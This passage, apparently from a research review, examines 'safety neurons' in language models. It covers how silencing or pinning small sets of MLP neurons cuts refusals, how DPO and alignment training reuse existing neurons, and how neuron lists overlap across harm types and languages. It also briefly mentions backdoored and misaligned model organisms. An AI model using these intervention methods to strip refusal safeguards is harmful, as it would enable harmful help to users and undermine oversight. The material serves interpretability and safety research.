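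This left 48 to 130 neurons per model. Li and colleagues reset all of them together and had GPT-4o judge the replies, telling it to count a warning without usable harmful content as a refusal. By that standard, most of the changes in Liu and colleagues' 520 replies would not have counted as compliance. Even so, refusals of direct harmful requests, averaged over versions with and without images, fell by 43 percentage points. In Qwen3-VL-2B they fell from 93% to 6%, but in Qwen3.5-9B only from 98% to 90%. Small sets of neurons can therefore control whether some models give harmful help, though the same method has little effect on others.

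### Comparing keywords with judges

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the change was only in the wording. They divided the drop in refusals according to the judge by the drop according to keyword matching. If both drops are 20 points, the ratio is 1, and the loss of refusal phrases comes with an equal rise in harmful help. If keyword refusals drop by 20 points but judged refusals drop by only 2, the ratio is 0.1, and most of the replies that lost their refusal phrases still gave no harmful help.

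They calculated the ratio on 200 questions from the Do-Not-Answer collection and on 472 harmful requests from their own benchmark, all without images:

| Model | Ratio, 472 requests | Ratio, 200 questions | Fall in keyword refusals, 200 questions (points) | Fall in judged refusals, 200 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 1.88 | 0.47 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.12 | 0.93 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
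| Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.09 | 23.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 28.0 | 16.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.66 | 0.52 | 22.0 | 11.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 21.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.46 | 0.42 | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.21 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 30.5 | 7.5 |

On the 200 questions, keyword refusals fell by an average of 25 points and judged refusals by 10, so more than half of the apparent effect was a change in wording. Judged refusals can also fall more than keyword refusals, because some replies keep a refusal phrase but help anyway, and because a model may lose refusals that never contained a listed phrase.

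Li and colleagues conclude that eight of the ten models show an effect on the decision to refuse, but they count ratios as low as 0.37 as an effect. If only ratios above 0.5 count, six models qualify on the 472 requests and four on the 200 questions. Gemma's ratio rises from 0.09 to 0.97 between the two sets, so neurons in the same model can seem to control either the wording or the decision, depending on the prompts.

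The rubric scores in Herring and colleagues' study suggest the same conclusion. They rose by only 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen, while keyword refusals fell by 54 and 67 points. As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains, StrongREJECT can give zero to a reply that doesn't refuse but has no useful content. Keyword matching can therefore count a warning as a success even when the rubric gives it zero.

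Herring and colleagues don't say whether the increases of 6% and 31% are points on the rubric's scale or relative changes. If they are points, dividing them by the falls in keyword refusals gives about 0.11 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen. These aren't true judge-to-keyword ratios, because a rubric score also depends on the quality of the help, but they suggest that much of the effect in Llama was on wording and that the Qwen models complied more often. If the increases are relative, the rise in harmful help could be even smaller.

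Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into learned features, to study how Gemma-2-9B responds to questions about itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. Removing 250 features linked to these questions cut refusals from 100% to 35% according to a phrase classifier. But compliance, which a model judge rated from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.2 on average, and that rise could have been chance. The model had mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers. Removing features linked to harmful requests raised compliance with those requests by 0.85, so these features did affect the outcome. The tests used no more than 20 prompts of each kind.

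Khindkar and Povarova also changed the wording on purpose, by adding a direction associated with harmful requests to questions about the model itself. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, an increase that random directions of the same size did not produce. More than 80% of the replies were still refusals.

Keyword matching doesn't always exaggerate an intervention's effect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that, in models edited to refuse less, keyword matching differed from a judge by an average of 7 points per model but did not undercount refusals overall.

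### Measurements that would separate the two

The most useful measurement would be the amount of usable harmful help in complete replies. Labeling each reply as a stock refusal, warning, evasion, partial help or full help would show what replaced the lost refusals. If stock refusals fall and warnings rise by the same amount, only the wording has changed, but if usable help rises, the neurons affect the decision. Human raters should check a sample of the altered model's replies, because an automated judge that works well on ordinary text may misclassify half-finished or degraded replies.

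Researchers also need to separate the effect of the neurons from that of the opening words. Kazei tested this on unanswerable questions by supplying the refusal opening without changing the model's activations. About a third of the replies ended as refusals, the same share as with the intervention, so in that case the intervention seemed to do little beyond changing the opening. A similar test for harmful requests would give the altered and unaltered models the same neutral opening and compare what follows. If the neurons control only the first words, the two models should continue similarly.

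The same comparison should include replies from models with random neurons silenced. Liu and colleagues did not generate any, reasoning that a change of less than 1% in the logit gap was unlikely to affect behavior. That is probably right, but their results show that replies can change from refusals to warnings without the gap reflecting it. To settle the disagreement over Qwen3-4B, researchers could silence and pin both the late neurons and the earlier one, then grade full replies to the same prompts with the same judge. This would show whether the neuron's position or the strength of the intervention determines when a change in wording becomes harmful help.

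## Does alignment training create safety neurons or make use of existing ones?

Alignment training seems mostly to use existing neurons. Some of the neurons that can control refusal in chat models already respond to harmful requests in the base model, where refusals are rare. Training changes when these neurons fire, and probably also how strongly and what later layers do with their output. Researchers know less about which of these changes matters most.

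### What training could change

A neuron's effect on refusal depends on its own weights and on the layers before and after it. Training could therefore produce a safety neuron in at least three ways, each of which predicts something different about the base model:

| What training does | Neuron's response in the base model | Effect of silencing it in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a new detector of harm | The same on harmful and harmless prompts | None on refusal |
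| Connects an existing detector to refusal | Different on harmful and harmless prompts | None on refusal |
| Makes an existing refusal neuron fire more strongly or at other tokens | Different, but weakly or at other tokens | Fewer of the model's rare refusals |

Recording activations is enough to test whether training created a new detector, but researchers have to intervene on the base model to tell the other two possibilities apart. Training could also do all three to different neurons.

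### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In an influential early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO stops GPT-2 medium from writing insults and obscenities. They trained a simple classifier on 561,808 online comments to find a direction in the residual stream associated with toxic text. They picked the 128 MLP neurons, out of 98,304, whose output vectors were closest to that direction. Many of these vectors make swearwords or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

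DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but it barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every set of parameters in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic neurons fired less because their input from the residual stream had shifted.

GPT-2's MLPs have no gate, so each neuron's activation depends on a single number, the match between its input weights and the residual stream. The GELU function turns this number into the activation, so a match of 2 gives 1.95. If earlier layers shift the stream so that the match falls to −1, the activation becomes −0.16, and the neuron contributes almost nothing even though its own weights haven't changed.

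Lee and colleagues traced the shift to tiny changes in the output vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons were inactive, which under GELU means a small negative activation rather than exactly zero. If DPO changes such a neuron's output vector by −0.01 in some direction and the neuron's activation is −0.1, its contribution in that direction rises by 0.001. A thousand such neurons would move the residual stream by 1. Spreading the change this thinly may help the model keep its other abilities. Lee and colleagues suspect the change is spread out because DPO penalizes the model for moving far from its original predictions.

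To check that the toxic neurons still worked, they strengthened the input weights of seven of them in the DPO model. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and perplexity hardly changed. They concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that DPO works mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, because a large enough boost to a few neurons could outweigh whatever else DPO had changed.

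### Toxic neurons explain little of the effect

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* tested whether DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons. If it does, setting these neurons in the pretrained model to their average activations from the DPO model should reduce toxicity almost as much as DPO does. Doing this for the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

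Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed the residual stream less toward toxicity and the rest pushed it more, which left a net reduction. Among the neurons that reduced toxicity, activations fell if the output vector pointed toward toxicity and rose if it pointed away. The original account, which covers only neurons that pointed toward toxicity and had positive activations before training, fits GPT-2 best. Copying the DPO activations of that whole group reproduced 41% of the effect in that small, old model but only 2–7% in the three larger ones.

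Both studies found that DPO barely changes the neurons themselves. In all four models, the neurons' output vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* also shifted activations directly, according to whether each output vector pointed toward or away from toxicity. Without any training, this lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in every model, although the generated text matched reference sentences somewhat less well. A model therefore doesn't need new neurons to become less toxic.

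Refusal may be different, because the models in both studies only continued a piece of text. To refuse, a model has to treat the text as a request, judge it and produce a kind of reply it rarely gave before alignment training.

### Refusal neurons before alignment training

Kazemi and colleagues looked for refusal neurons in base models. In each of four Qwen3 chat models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, they had already found a single neuron that suppressed refusal when its activation was held at a fixed value. They then recorded the same neuron in each model's base version. In all four, its activations largely separated 100 harmful requests from 100 ordinary instructions.

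The neuron fired at different tokens in the chat and base models. In the chat models, it fired at the markers that follow the user's request and open the assistant's turn. In the three smaller base models, it fired on the harmful words themselves, such as "bomb", and in the largest base model it fired at the start of the continuation. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the neuron already responded to harm before alignment training, and that training changed when it fires.

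This is good evidence that training did not build these neurons from scratch. It is less certain what they detect in the base model. Most ordinary instructions have nothing to do with dangerous subjects, so a neuron that responded to the word "bomb" in any context would also separate the two sets. In a chat model, Kazemi and colleagues show that a refusal neuron stays inactive on a question about a "murder of crows", which suggests that it responds to more than the word. The same test on base models would show whether training turned a detector of dangerous words into a detector of dangerous requests. Their scoring also used each neuron's most extreme value at any token, which gives longer prompts more chances to score highly.

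The change in timing implies a change elsewhere in the model, because a neuron at the start of the assistant's turn can respond to the request only if attention has carried information about it there. Training may have strengthened this transfer, or it may simply have taught the model what the chat markers mean. In the second case, a base model could show a similar pattern with a format it already knows, such as a plain list of questions and answers.

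### Why silencing does so little in base models

Herring and colleagues intervened on base models as well as recording from them. They applied their selection rule separately to the base and instruct versions of eight Llama and Qwen models. In the two model pairs they analyzed layer by layer, the selected neurons clustered in roughly the last tenth of the layers both before and after training. This is weaker evidence of reuse than the Qwen3 result because it shows only that the neurons are in the same layers, not that they are the same neurons. The rule also selects neurons in late layers for prompts about capital cities, so the clustering has little to do with harm.

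When Herring and colleagues silenced the selected neurons in a small Llama base model, it answered a question about picking locks by saying that lock picking is a skill people can learn, instead of repeating the question. Amplifying the neurons produced advice about padlocks. In the instruct version, silencing them led the model to comply, and amplifying them made its refusal firmer. The researchers conclude that training changes what the neurons do rather than where they are. *Model Neuroscience*, a summary from their employer, Nous Research, says that training connects an existing structure to a "behavioral gate".

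These results are compatible with those of Kazemi and colleagues, because a neuron can detect harm before anything downstream turns its signal into a refusal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, both before and after training, and the logit gap between refusal and compliance is

gap = −2 + w × activation

Here w is the strength of the connection from the neuron to refusal. If w is 0 in the base model, the gap is −2 on every prompt and silencing the neuron doesn't change it. If training raises w to 1, the gap on harmful prompts becomes 1 and the model refuses. Silencing the neuron then returns the gap to −2. In the base model, the same neuron could still influence what the reply is about through other connections.

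But the base models' refusal rates don't fully support the claim that silencing had no effect on refusal. Base models seldom refuse, so there is little room for a fall. The percentages of 100 harmful requests that they refused, according to keyword matching, were:

| Base model | Before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 2.0 |
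| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.4 | 21.2 |

The refusal rate fell in seven of the eight models, and the average went from 12.1% to 8.1%. That is a relative drop of a third, compared with about three-quarters in the instruct models. We can learn almost nothing from a model that starts at 2% or 4%. The two largest models started with higher rates and also fell the most. Some of this could be chance, and keyword matching is unreliable on the rambling text that base models often write. Still, it is possible that large base models have a weak refusal mechanism that training strengthens.

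Amplification is a better test, since a low refusal rate has room to rise. Herring and colleagues report that amplification never made a base model refuse, which is better explained by a missing connection than by a weak signal. But their published examples cover only one question in two small models. There is also evidence against a missing connection. When Chen and colleagues copied activations from DPO models into base models, the replies became much safer, so the later layers of those base models could already turn the right activations into safer text.

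### Attention or MLP weights?

If the neurons existed before training, something else must have changed to make the model refuse. Liu and colleagues argue that it was attention. They compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after alignment training and found that every change above their threshold was in the attention layers. None of the 50 safety neurons they had identified overlapped with the changed weights. In their view, training modifies attention so that it sends safety signals through existing MLP neurons.

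This would fit the change in timing in Qwen3. It would also fit Weng and colleagues' finding that training increases the MLPs' contribution to refusal, since an MLP with fixed weights can contribute more if attention gives it a stronger signal. But comparing weights can't show which changes caused the refusals. In GPT-2, DPO worked through changes to MLP weights that were individually so small that a threshold would have hidden them. A more direct test would be to put the chat model's attention weights into the base model, leave the MLPs unchanged, and see whether the resulting model refuses. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the attention and MLP weights developed together.

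Liu and colleagues also report that the base model already had a logit gap of about 4 in favor of refusal, which training raised to about 16. They interpret the initial gap as a sign of weak safety behavior learned from filtered pretraining data. But the same base model refused only 20% of requests in Herring and colleagues' test, so a positive gap seems to be a poor predictor of refusal before alignment. One likely reason is that the refusal tokens include "I", which also begins many ordinary sentences.

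A model can also learn much of its safe behavior without rebuilding its MLP neurons or changing its attention layers. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which could only make existing MLP neurons fire more or less strongly, yet their DPO models were much safer than the base models. Changes in early layers may still have led some later neurons to respond to new things. Full fine-tuning can change more of the model and may make it safer in a different way.

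### Fine-tuning for other behaviors

Research on quite different kinds of training supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

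The fine-tuned models were model organisms, which researchers train to have a known flaw in order to study it. Some had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to find the neurons behind each trained behavior and to build methods for detecting hidden behaviors from the weights.

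They also studied unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, much as DPO left GPT-2's toxic neurons in place. The study didn't train any of these models to refuse, so it supports reuse as a general tendency of fine-tuning but doesn't show how far this holds for refusal.

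## Are the neurons the same across prompts and kinds of harm?

A selector picks mostly the same neurons on new prompts of the same general kind, but its lists for different kinds of harm overlap only partly. The effects of changing the neurons seem to carry over to new requests more widely than the lists do.

Safety neurons can be stable across prompts in two ways. Selection is stable if new prompts lead to the same neurons, and transfer succeeds if neurons chosen with one set of prompts have a similar effect on another set. Either can happen without the other. Because refusal is redundant, two sets with no neurons in common can both affect it. A neuron can also be selected every time without affecting refusal, so a stable ranking can still be wrong.

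### Measuring overlap

Some studies report overlap as a percentage of each list. Others use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 are identified using hate requests, and neurons 2, 3, 4 and 5 using fraud requests. The two lists share three neurons, or 75% of each list. Together they contain five different neurons, so their Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6. For two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of J, the shared fraction of each list is 2J/(1 + J).

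Either number should be compared with a baseline, because the overlap expected by chance grows with the size of the lists. Two random lists that each contain 1% of a model's neurons will share about 1% of their members, and lists that each contain 20% will share about 20%. Neurons that are active on all text also raise the overlap. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that, in each of three models, 94–95% of the neurons activated by harmless English tasks were also active on safety-critical prompts. If harmless and harmful prompts activate so many of the same neurons, a high overlap between two kinds of harm is weak evidence that they share safety neurons, unless the selector filters out general-purpose neurons.

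### New samples of prompts

Liu and colleagues split their harmful prompts into random halves and ran perturbation probing on each half. In Qwen3-4B, each resulting list had 50 neurons, and the two lists had 47 in common, or 94%. Two random lists of 50 from the model's 350,208 neurons would almost never share a neuron.

Changing the method altered the list of neurons more than changing the prompts did. Besides misspelling the requests, Liu and colleagues compared them with other prompts on the same topic and, separately, blanked out the dangerous words. Any two of these three methods agreed on only 31 to 36 of the 50 neurons. The list also depended on which tokens defined the logit gap. Cutting the compliance-opening tokens from five to two kept 78 to 86% of the neurons, but switching to a different refusal token kept only 30%. In Llama-3.1-8B, separate lists for the first four tokens of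 a refusal shared only one to five neurons out of 50. The 94% figure therefore applies to the neurons behind one way of opening a refusal, and a model may use many others in the rest of the reply.

Chen and colleagues used different kinds of prompts to choose which neurons to copy, then compared the effects of copying them. The three lists chosen with safety-related prompts worked best and had similar effects, although one came from jailbreaks and the others from plainer requests. The lists are therefore roughly interchangeable, but they may not contain the same neurons, since the test compared only their effects.

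### Transfer to new requests

Liu and colleagues chose their neurons using 16 prompts about weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and violence. Silencing these neurons lowered the logit gap nearly as much on the 200 new HarmBench requests as on the original prompts. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as uniform across kinds of harm, including chemical and biological threats, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Their evidence is that the drop was statistically significant in every category (p < 0.00001), which shows an effect in each but not that the effects were equally large.

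The ranking of neurons within the list may transfer less well. On HarmBench, silencing the top 10 neurons lowered the gap by only 1.8%, and silencing the top 20 lowered it by 39.7%. In a separate comparison on the same model, silencing 10 neurons produced a 56% drop. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but researchers who keep only the few highest-ranked neurons could find that those neurons have little effect on new prompts. These results also concern the opening of the reply, since silencing these neurons mostly changed the wording of refusals.

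Effects on harmful help also transfer to new prompts, though unevenly. Li and colleagues compared keywords with a judge on 200 questions from Do-Not-Answer, a collection they hadn't used to find their neurons. The drop in refusals on these questions, as counted by the judge, varied widely between models.

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, by making models refuse more. They found the columns of the MLP output matrices that best distinguished refusals from compliant replies for one kind of harm, then changed only those columns. In Llama-3.1-8B, a change based on crime prompts raised refusals of crime requests from 42.2% to 83.6%. It also raised the model's safety score on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 32% to 83.8%, and on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of harm, from 75% to 95.2%. The model refused only 2.6% of matched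 harmless requests. However, such requests can be easy to recognize as safe, so some of the transfer could still come from a general tendency to refuse.

The starting score of 75% on SORRY-Bench also weakens Eswar and colleagues' evidence of transfer. Their hate and crime changes gave refusal rates of 76–98% on that benchmark, and the lower end may be little better than the original model, although the two studies used different judges.

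### Suicide prompts

Liu and colleagues also ran their selector on suicide prompts alone. The resulting list shared 33 of its 50 neurons (66%) with the general one. The most important neuron in the general list wasn't in the top 500 for suicide, while the most important neuron for suicide ranked 11th in the general list. Misspelling changed that second neuron's activation about twice as much on suicide prompts as on the general ones.

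The lists are more alike near the top than these two neurons suggest. The five most important neurons for suicide are all among the top 11 in the general list, and 16 of the top 20 general neurons are in the top 50 for suicide.

An overlap of 66% is well below the 94% for random halves of the prompts, so the kind of harm probably matters. But it is within the 62–72% range of overlap between different methods of choosing neurons for refusal. A list based on one topic also depends on how the model splits a few misspelled words into tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

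Silencing the general set oddly changed the researchers' labels for 7 of 17 replies to suicide prompts from "unclear" to "refusal". In one published example, the original reply began "I am unable to provide information" and the altered one began "I cannot provide information". Both are refusals, so the altered reply is worded slightly more firmly but isn't clearly safer. In another example, the altered model dropped its refusal to glorify suicide and started writing a short story.

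Liu and colleagues suggest that the general set includes neurons that soften the phrasing, and that silencing this set left the suicide-specific neurons intact. But silencing the general set also silenced 33 of the 50 suicide-specific neurons, including the top five. The other 17, or parts of the model outside both sets, may have sustained the refusals. Silencing those 17 as well would help show which.

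### Hate and crime, medical and legal

Eswar and colleagues compared the rows that relevance propagation picked for different kinds of request. In Qwen3-8B, the top 1% of rows formed two groups, with adult content in neither. The table compares their results with the others, converting between the two measures of overlap:

| Lists compared | Jaccard index | Shared part of each list | Shared by chance |
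|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves of prompts (Liu and colleagues) | 0.89 | 94% | 0.01% |
| General and suicide (Liu and colleagues) | 0.49 | 66% | 0.01% |
| Hate and crime (Eswar and colleagues) | 0.445 | 62% | 1% |
| Medical and legal (Eswar and colleagues) | 0.287 | 45% | 1% |
| Hate or crime with medical or legal (Eswar and colleagues) | At most 0.13 | At most 23% | 1% |
| Five kinds of harm, average (Kasliwal and colleagues) | 0.571 | 73% | 20% |

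Llama-3.1-8B showed the same two groups less clearly. Eswar and colleagues conclude that models organize refusal partly by kind of harm. This is plausible because a request for medical or legal advice is often risky only if the user relies on the answer instead of a professional's, while requests involving hate or crime are directly intended to cause harm.

Noise could also explain the groups. Far fewer rows responded strongly to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts for medical and legal requests than for hate. A weaker signal makes a ranking noisier, and a noisy list overlaps less with every other list. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing two lists from separate samples of medical prompts. If those shared only about 45% of their rows, the medical and legal lists would be as similar as two lists for the same kind of request.

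These rows also promote compliance, so the neurons that produce the model's refusals may be grouped differently.

Kasliwal and colleagues studied the same five kinds of request in Llama-3.1-8B and found no such separation. The Jaccard index for every pair was between 0.54 and 0.61. Their lists each contained 20% of the candidates, so they would overlap more by chance than shorter lists. The selected candidates were also concentrated in the early and final layers, which further raises the overlap expected by chance. For example, if they all came from 40% of the layers, random lists drawn from those layers would share half their members on average.

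The selectors also pick out different things. Kasliwal and colleagues compare refusals with compliant replies to the same harmful prompts, so their lists can include anything that helps produce a refusal, whatever the topic. This is likely to overstate how much different kinds of harm share. Eswar and colleagues subtract each row's rank on matched harmless prompts, which removes much of what the topics have in common and is likely to understate the overlap.

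### Jailbreaks, conversations and harmless requests

A neuron can stay important while its activation changes. One expert used *NeuroBreak*, a visual analysis tool, to compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and found neurons whose contribution had changed from suppressing harmful content to supporting it. This is a single case study, but it shows why neurons identified using plain harmful requests may behave differently during a jailbreak.

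Recordings from only the middle of a reply can also miss units linked to refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) studied Gemma-2 with a transcoder, a second network that breaks an MLP's computation into units that are easier to interpret. In its example, the units linked to refusal were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful text, then fired again at the markers that open a new assistant turn.

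There is little neuron-level evidence on refusal in longer conversations. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) found that the signal along the refusal direction can fade to almost nothing over a few turns, but it didn't trace this to neurons. Liu and colleagues compared single questions with conversations, but for a different behavior. Qwen3.5-2B abandoned a correct answer on 36.7% of 30 questions when the user objected, and silencing 20 neurons stopped this. The model also corrected false claims in single questions 51.5% of the time, and silencing 10 such neurons stopped that too. The neurons seem to make the model question what it has just read, whether that is a user's false claim or its own correct answer. Safety neurons could similarly have different effects in different conversations.

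Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse may involve some of the same neurons as harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts and called the remaining wording a refusal trigger, which could be a harmless phrase such as "write a guide to making". In the models' internal states, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless requests they answered. The study didn't examine individual neurons. Eswar and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their changes to weight rows increased refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous.

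### One general set or a core with specialized parts?

The evidence fits a shared core of neurons with more specialized parts better than a single set for all harm. The suicide and general lists share most, but not all, of their top neurons. Even the least similar pairs of lists in Eswar and colleagues' study may share many more rows than chance would predict.

Individual neurons also respond to different themes. Kazemi and colleagues found the text that most strongly activated the neurons they had used to suppress refusal. The one in Llama-3.1-8B responded to several kinds of age-restricted and legally regulated content, while the one in Llama-3.1-70B responded to organized crime, with words such as "conspired" and "orchestrated". Of the three in Qwen3-14B, one responded to explicit content and another to getting around rules. Pinning the organized-crime neuron still suppressed refusal on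 most of JailbreakBench's varied requests, but this doesn't show that the neuron normally responds to every kind of harm.

The specialized parts may affect the model's explanation for refusing more than its decision to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) derived one direction from refusals on safety grounds and another from cases where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In Llama, adding either direction made the model refuse many more prompts of both kinds, but the choice of direction changed the reason it gave. Joad and colleagues likewise found that the most common type of explanation depended on which of their 11 refusal directions they added. In Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova measured an angle of about 75° between the direction for harmful requests and the one for questions about the model itself. At 90°, the two directions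 would have nothing in common.

All of these results concern directions, and researchers have yet to show the same division among neurons. To do so, they could silence only the neurons specific to suicide and test the model on both suicide and fraud requests, then repeat the test with the neurons specific to fraud. If silencing each set affected only its own topic, the neurons would be specialized. If silencing either set had the same effect on both topics, the differences between the lists would probably come from the selector. Researchers should grade replies for both harmful help and the reason given, because a neuron specific to one kind of harm could change only how the model explains its refusal.

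## Are they shared across languages, and between text and images?

Languages share some safety neurons, and silencing the shared ones weakens refusal in several languages. But a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in another language, because the shared neurons may respond too weakly to it there. In models that accept both text and images, the neurons behind text refusals also contribute to refusals of harmful images, and very few neurons seem to affect only image refusals.

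### Refusal in languages with little training data

Models refuse less reliably in languages that make up little of their training data. On the benchmark *LSR* (2026), refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave Qwen2.5-14B the same harmful prompts in five languages. The model complied with 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The number of speakers doesn't explain the order, since Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian has about 5 million.

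In these figures, every reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, including confused or useless ones. In Belarusian, only about two-thirds of the compliant replies counted as successful attacks.

### Finding safety neurons in each language

The "neurons" in *Who Transfers Safety?* are rows and columns of the attention matrices, not MLP hidden units. The researchers removed each one and measured how far the model's output vector moved. They averaged this over 802 jailbreak prompts paired with safe refusals and kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer. They then made a second list from 1,000 harmless prompts and subtracted it from the first. The neurons that remain are a language's safety neurons.

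A language's shared neurons are the safety neurons that also appear in the English set. The neurons Thai shares with English can therefore differ from those Bengali shares with it, and there is no single shared set for all languages.

The researchers silenced both kinds of neuron set in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful replies to two collections of translated harmful requests. The results for shared neurons exclude English.

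| Model and benchmark | All safety neurons | Random control | Shared neurons | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | +25.9 | −0.2 | +9.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | +32.6 | +2.7 | +11.9 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | +36.8 | +1.3 | +6.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | +36.0 | +2.8 | +5.7 | +1.4 |

The shared neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But silencing them has only about a sixth of the effect of silencing all the safety neurons in Llama, and a little over a third in Qwen, although the paper describes the effects as comparable. Most of the effect of silencing all the safety neurons therefore depends on neurons outside the shared set, or on silencing both groups together.

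In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in the MLPs of the same two models. The percentages they report imply that their neurons are outputs of the gate and up projections, which is close to the usual definition. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, in absolute terms and relative to its normal variation. They kept the top 5,000 neurons for each of six languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali.

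Roughly 1,050 neurons in Qwen and 1,350 in Llama were on all six lists. Silencing them raised the average rate of harmful replies on MultiJail from 16% to 69% in Qwen and from 27% to 72% in Llama. Silencing all 5,000 neurons on a language's own list raised it only a little further, to about 77% in Qwen and 76% in Llama. Silencing random sets with the same number of neurons in each module had almost no effect.

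Xie and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are mainly responsible for refusal. Another explanation is that neurons on all six lists tend to rank near the top of each one, so their high scores could matter more than their being shared across languages. Silencing the top 1,050 English neurons would help to distinguish between these explanations. The prompts were also translations of one another, so a neuron that responds to a topic such as weapons could appear on every list.

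### Why researchers disagree about the overlap

Zhao and colleagues compared safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that any two of these languages typically shared less than 30% of them. They conclude that each language has its own safety neurons and that safety can't transfer between languages.

The overlap figures in *Safety Kernel* are closer to those of Xie and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. The neurons common to all six languages made up 21% of each language's list in Qwen and 27% in Llama, so any two languages shared at least that much. An overlap of 25% means that most of the neurons on each list are different, but it is far more than chance would produce in lists this short.

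Zhao and colleagues' selection rule also makes low overlap more likely, because a neuron must pass a fixed threshold on every harmful query. Suppose the threshold is 1, and removing a neuron moves the layer's output by 1.1 on every English query. In Thai, it moves the output by 0.9 on half the queries and 1.3 on the other half. The average is 1.1 in both languages, but the rule keeps the neuron only for English. A rule based on averages, such as the one in *Who Transfers Safety?*, would give the neuron the same score in both.

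The lists this rule produces vary with the choice of harmful prompts as well as the language. To measure the effect of language, researchers would need to compare how much the lists differ between languages with how much they differ between separate samples of prompts in one language.

The other differences between the studies could raise or lower the overlap. Zhao and colleagues included both attention and MLP weights, and they didn't subtract neurons that matter for harmless text, which should raise the overlap. They also tested older models.

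The choice of languages mattered less in *Safety Kernel*. Leaving out one language at a time made the shared set 8.3% larger on average, with increases ranging from 4.0% without Italian to 17.6% without Bengali. Bengali therefore differed most from the others, but no single language determined most of the set.

### Do safer languages have more safety neurons?

*Who Transfers Safety?* reports that models are safer in languages with more safety neurons, and treats a shortage of these neurons as a main cause of unsafe replies. It gives no correlation coefficient.

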